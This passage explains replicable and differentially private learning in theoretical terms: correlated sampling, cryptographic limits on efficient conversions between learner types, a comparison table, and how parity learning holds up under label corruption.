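The opposite conversion needs a property called perfect generalisation: for almost every sample, the distribution of the algorithm's outputs is close to one that depends only on the population. A private algorithm gains this property when it has enough data. Two runs on different samples then have similar output distributions, and a technique called correlated sampling makes them choose the same output:

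1. Use the shared seed to generate a list of random pairs, each consisting of a possible output and a number between 0 and 1.
2. Return the first output whose number is below its probability under the algorithm's own distribution.

Since the two distributions nearly agree, both runs almost always stop at the same pair. The method requires a finite set of outputs and increases the sample size from n to about n².

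This increase is sometimes unavoidable. To estimate the biases of d independent coins to a fixed accuracy, an ordinary algorithm needs about log d samples, a private one about √d and a replicable one about d. For d = 10,000, these are about 9, 100 and 10,000, ignoring constants and further logarithms.

### Where the equivalences break

Correlated sampling can be extremely slow, because if the outputs are strings of d bits, it may have to go through about 2^d pairs on the list before accepting one. Bun and colleagues show that no fast conversion can exist in general if a suitable form of public-key encryption is secure. In their example, every data point is a random encryption of the same hidden bit, and the task is to output any encryption of that bit.

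A private algorithm can pick one data point and re-randomise it, which gives a fresh encryption of the same bit. A replicable algorithm would have to return one particular encryption for each bit, and anyone could use such an algorithm to break the encryption. An attacker would encrypt 0 many times with the public key and run the algorithm on the results to find its standard answer for 0, then do the same for 1. To decrypt an unknown message, the attacker would re-randomise it many times, run the algorithm on these copies and compare the output with the two standard answers.

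Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning*, state that this result assumes only that one-way functions exist, but the proof by Bun and colleagues uses public-key encryption, which requires a stronger assumption. Bun and colleagues prove that one-way functions are necessary for any such separation and leave open whether they are sufficient.

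Kalavasis and colleagues examine which other conversions are efficient, including those that involve online learners. These learners must predict labels one at a time, even if an adversary chooses the order of the examples.

| Conversion between learners | Is there a fast general method? |
|---|---|
| Statistical query to replicable | Yes |
| Replicable to approximately private | Yes |
| Approximately private to replicable | No, if suitable public-key encryption is secure |
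| Purely private to replicable | Known method can take time exponential in the complexity of the class |
| Replicable to online | No, if one-way functions exist |
| Replicable to statistical query, for a known input distribution | No |

Parities explain the last row. With 100 coordinates and 110 uniformly random examples, the labels determine the parity uniquely about 99.9% of the time. Gaussian elimination therefore finds the same answer on almost any two samples, which makes it replicable. No efficient statistical query algorithm, however, can learn parities. Under some other input distributions, more than one parity often fits the examples, and elimination is no longer replicable. Kalavasis and colleagues give a replicable method for some of these distributions, and it is fast when a shallow decision tree can compute the probability of each input.

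Replicability concerns only clean samples, so it does not by itself protect against corruption. One false label among the 110 almost always leaves the equations with no solution. Running elimination on many separate batches and privately selecting the most common answer gives some protection, since each false label spoils only one batch. But an adversary who can falsify one label in every 110 can spoil every batch. Higher dimensions require larger batches, so the tolerable corruption rate falls roughly as 1/d.
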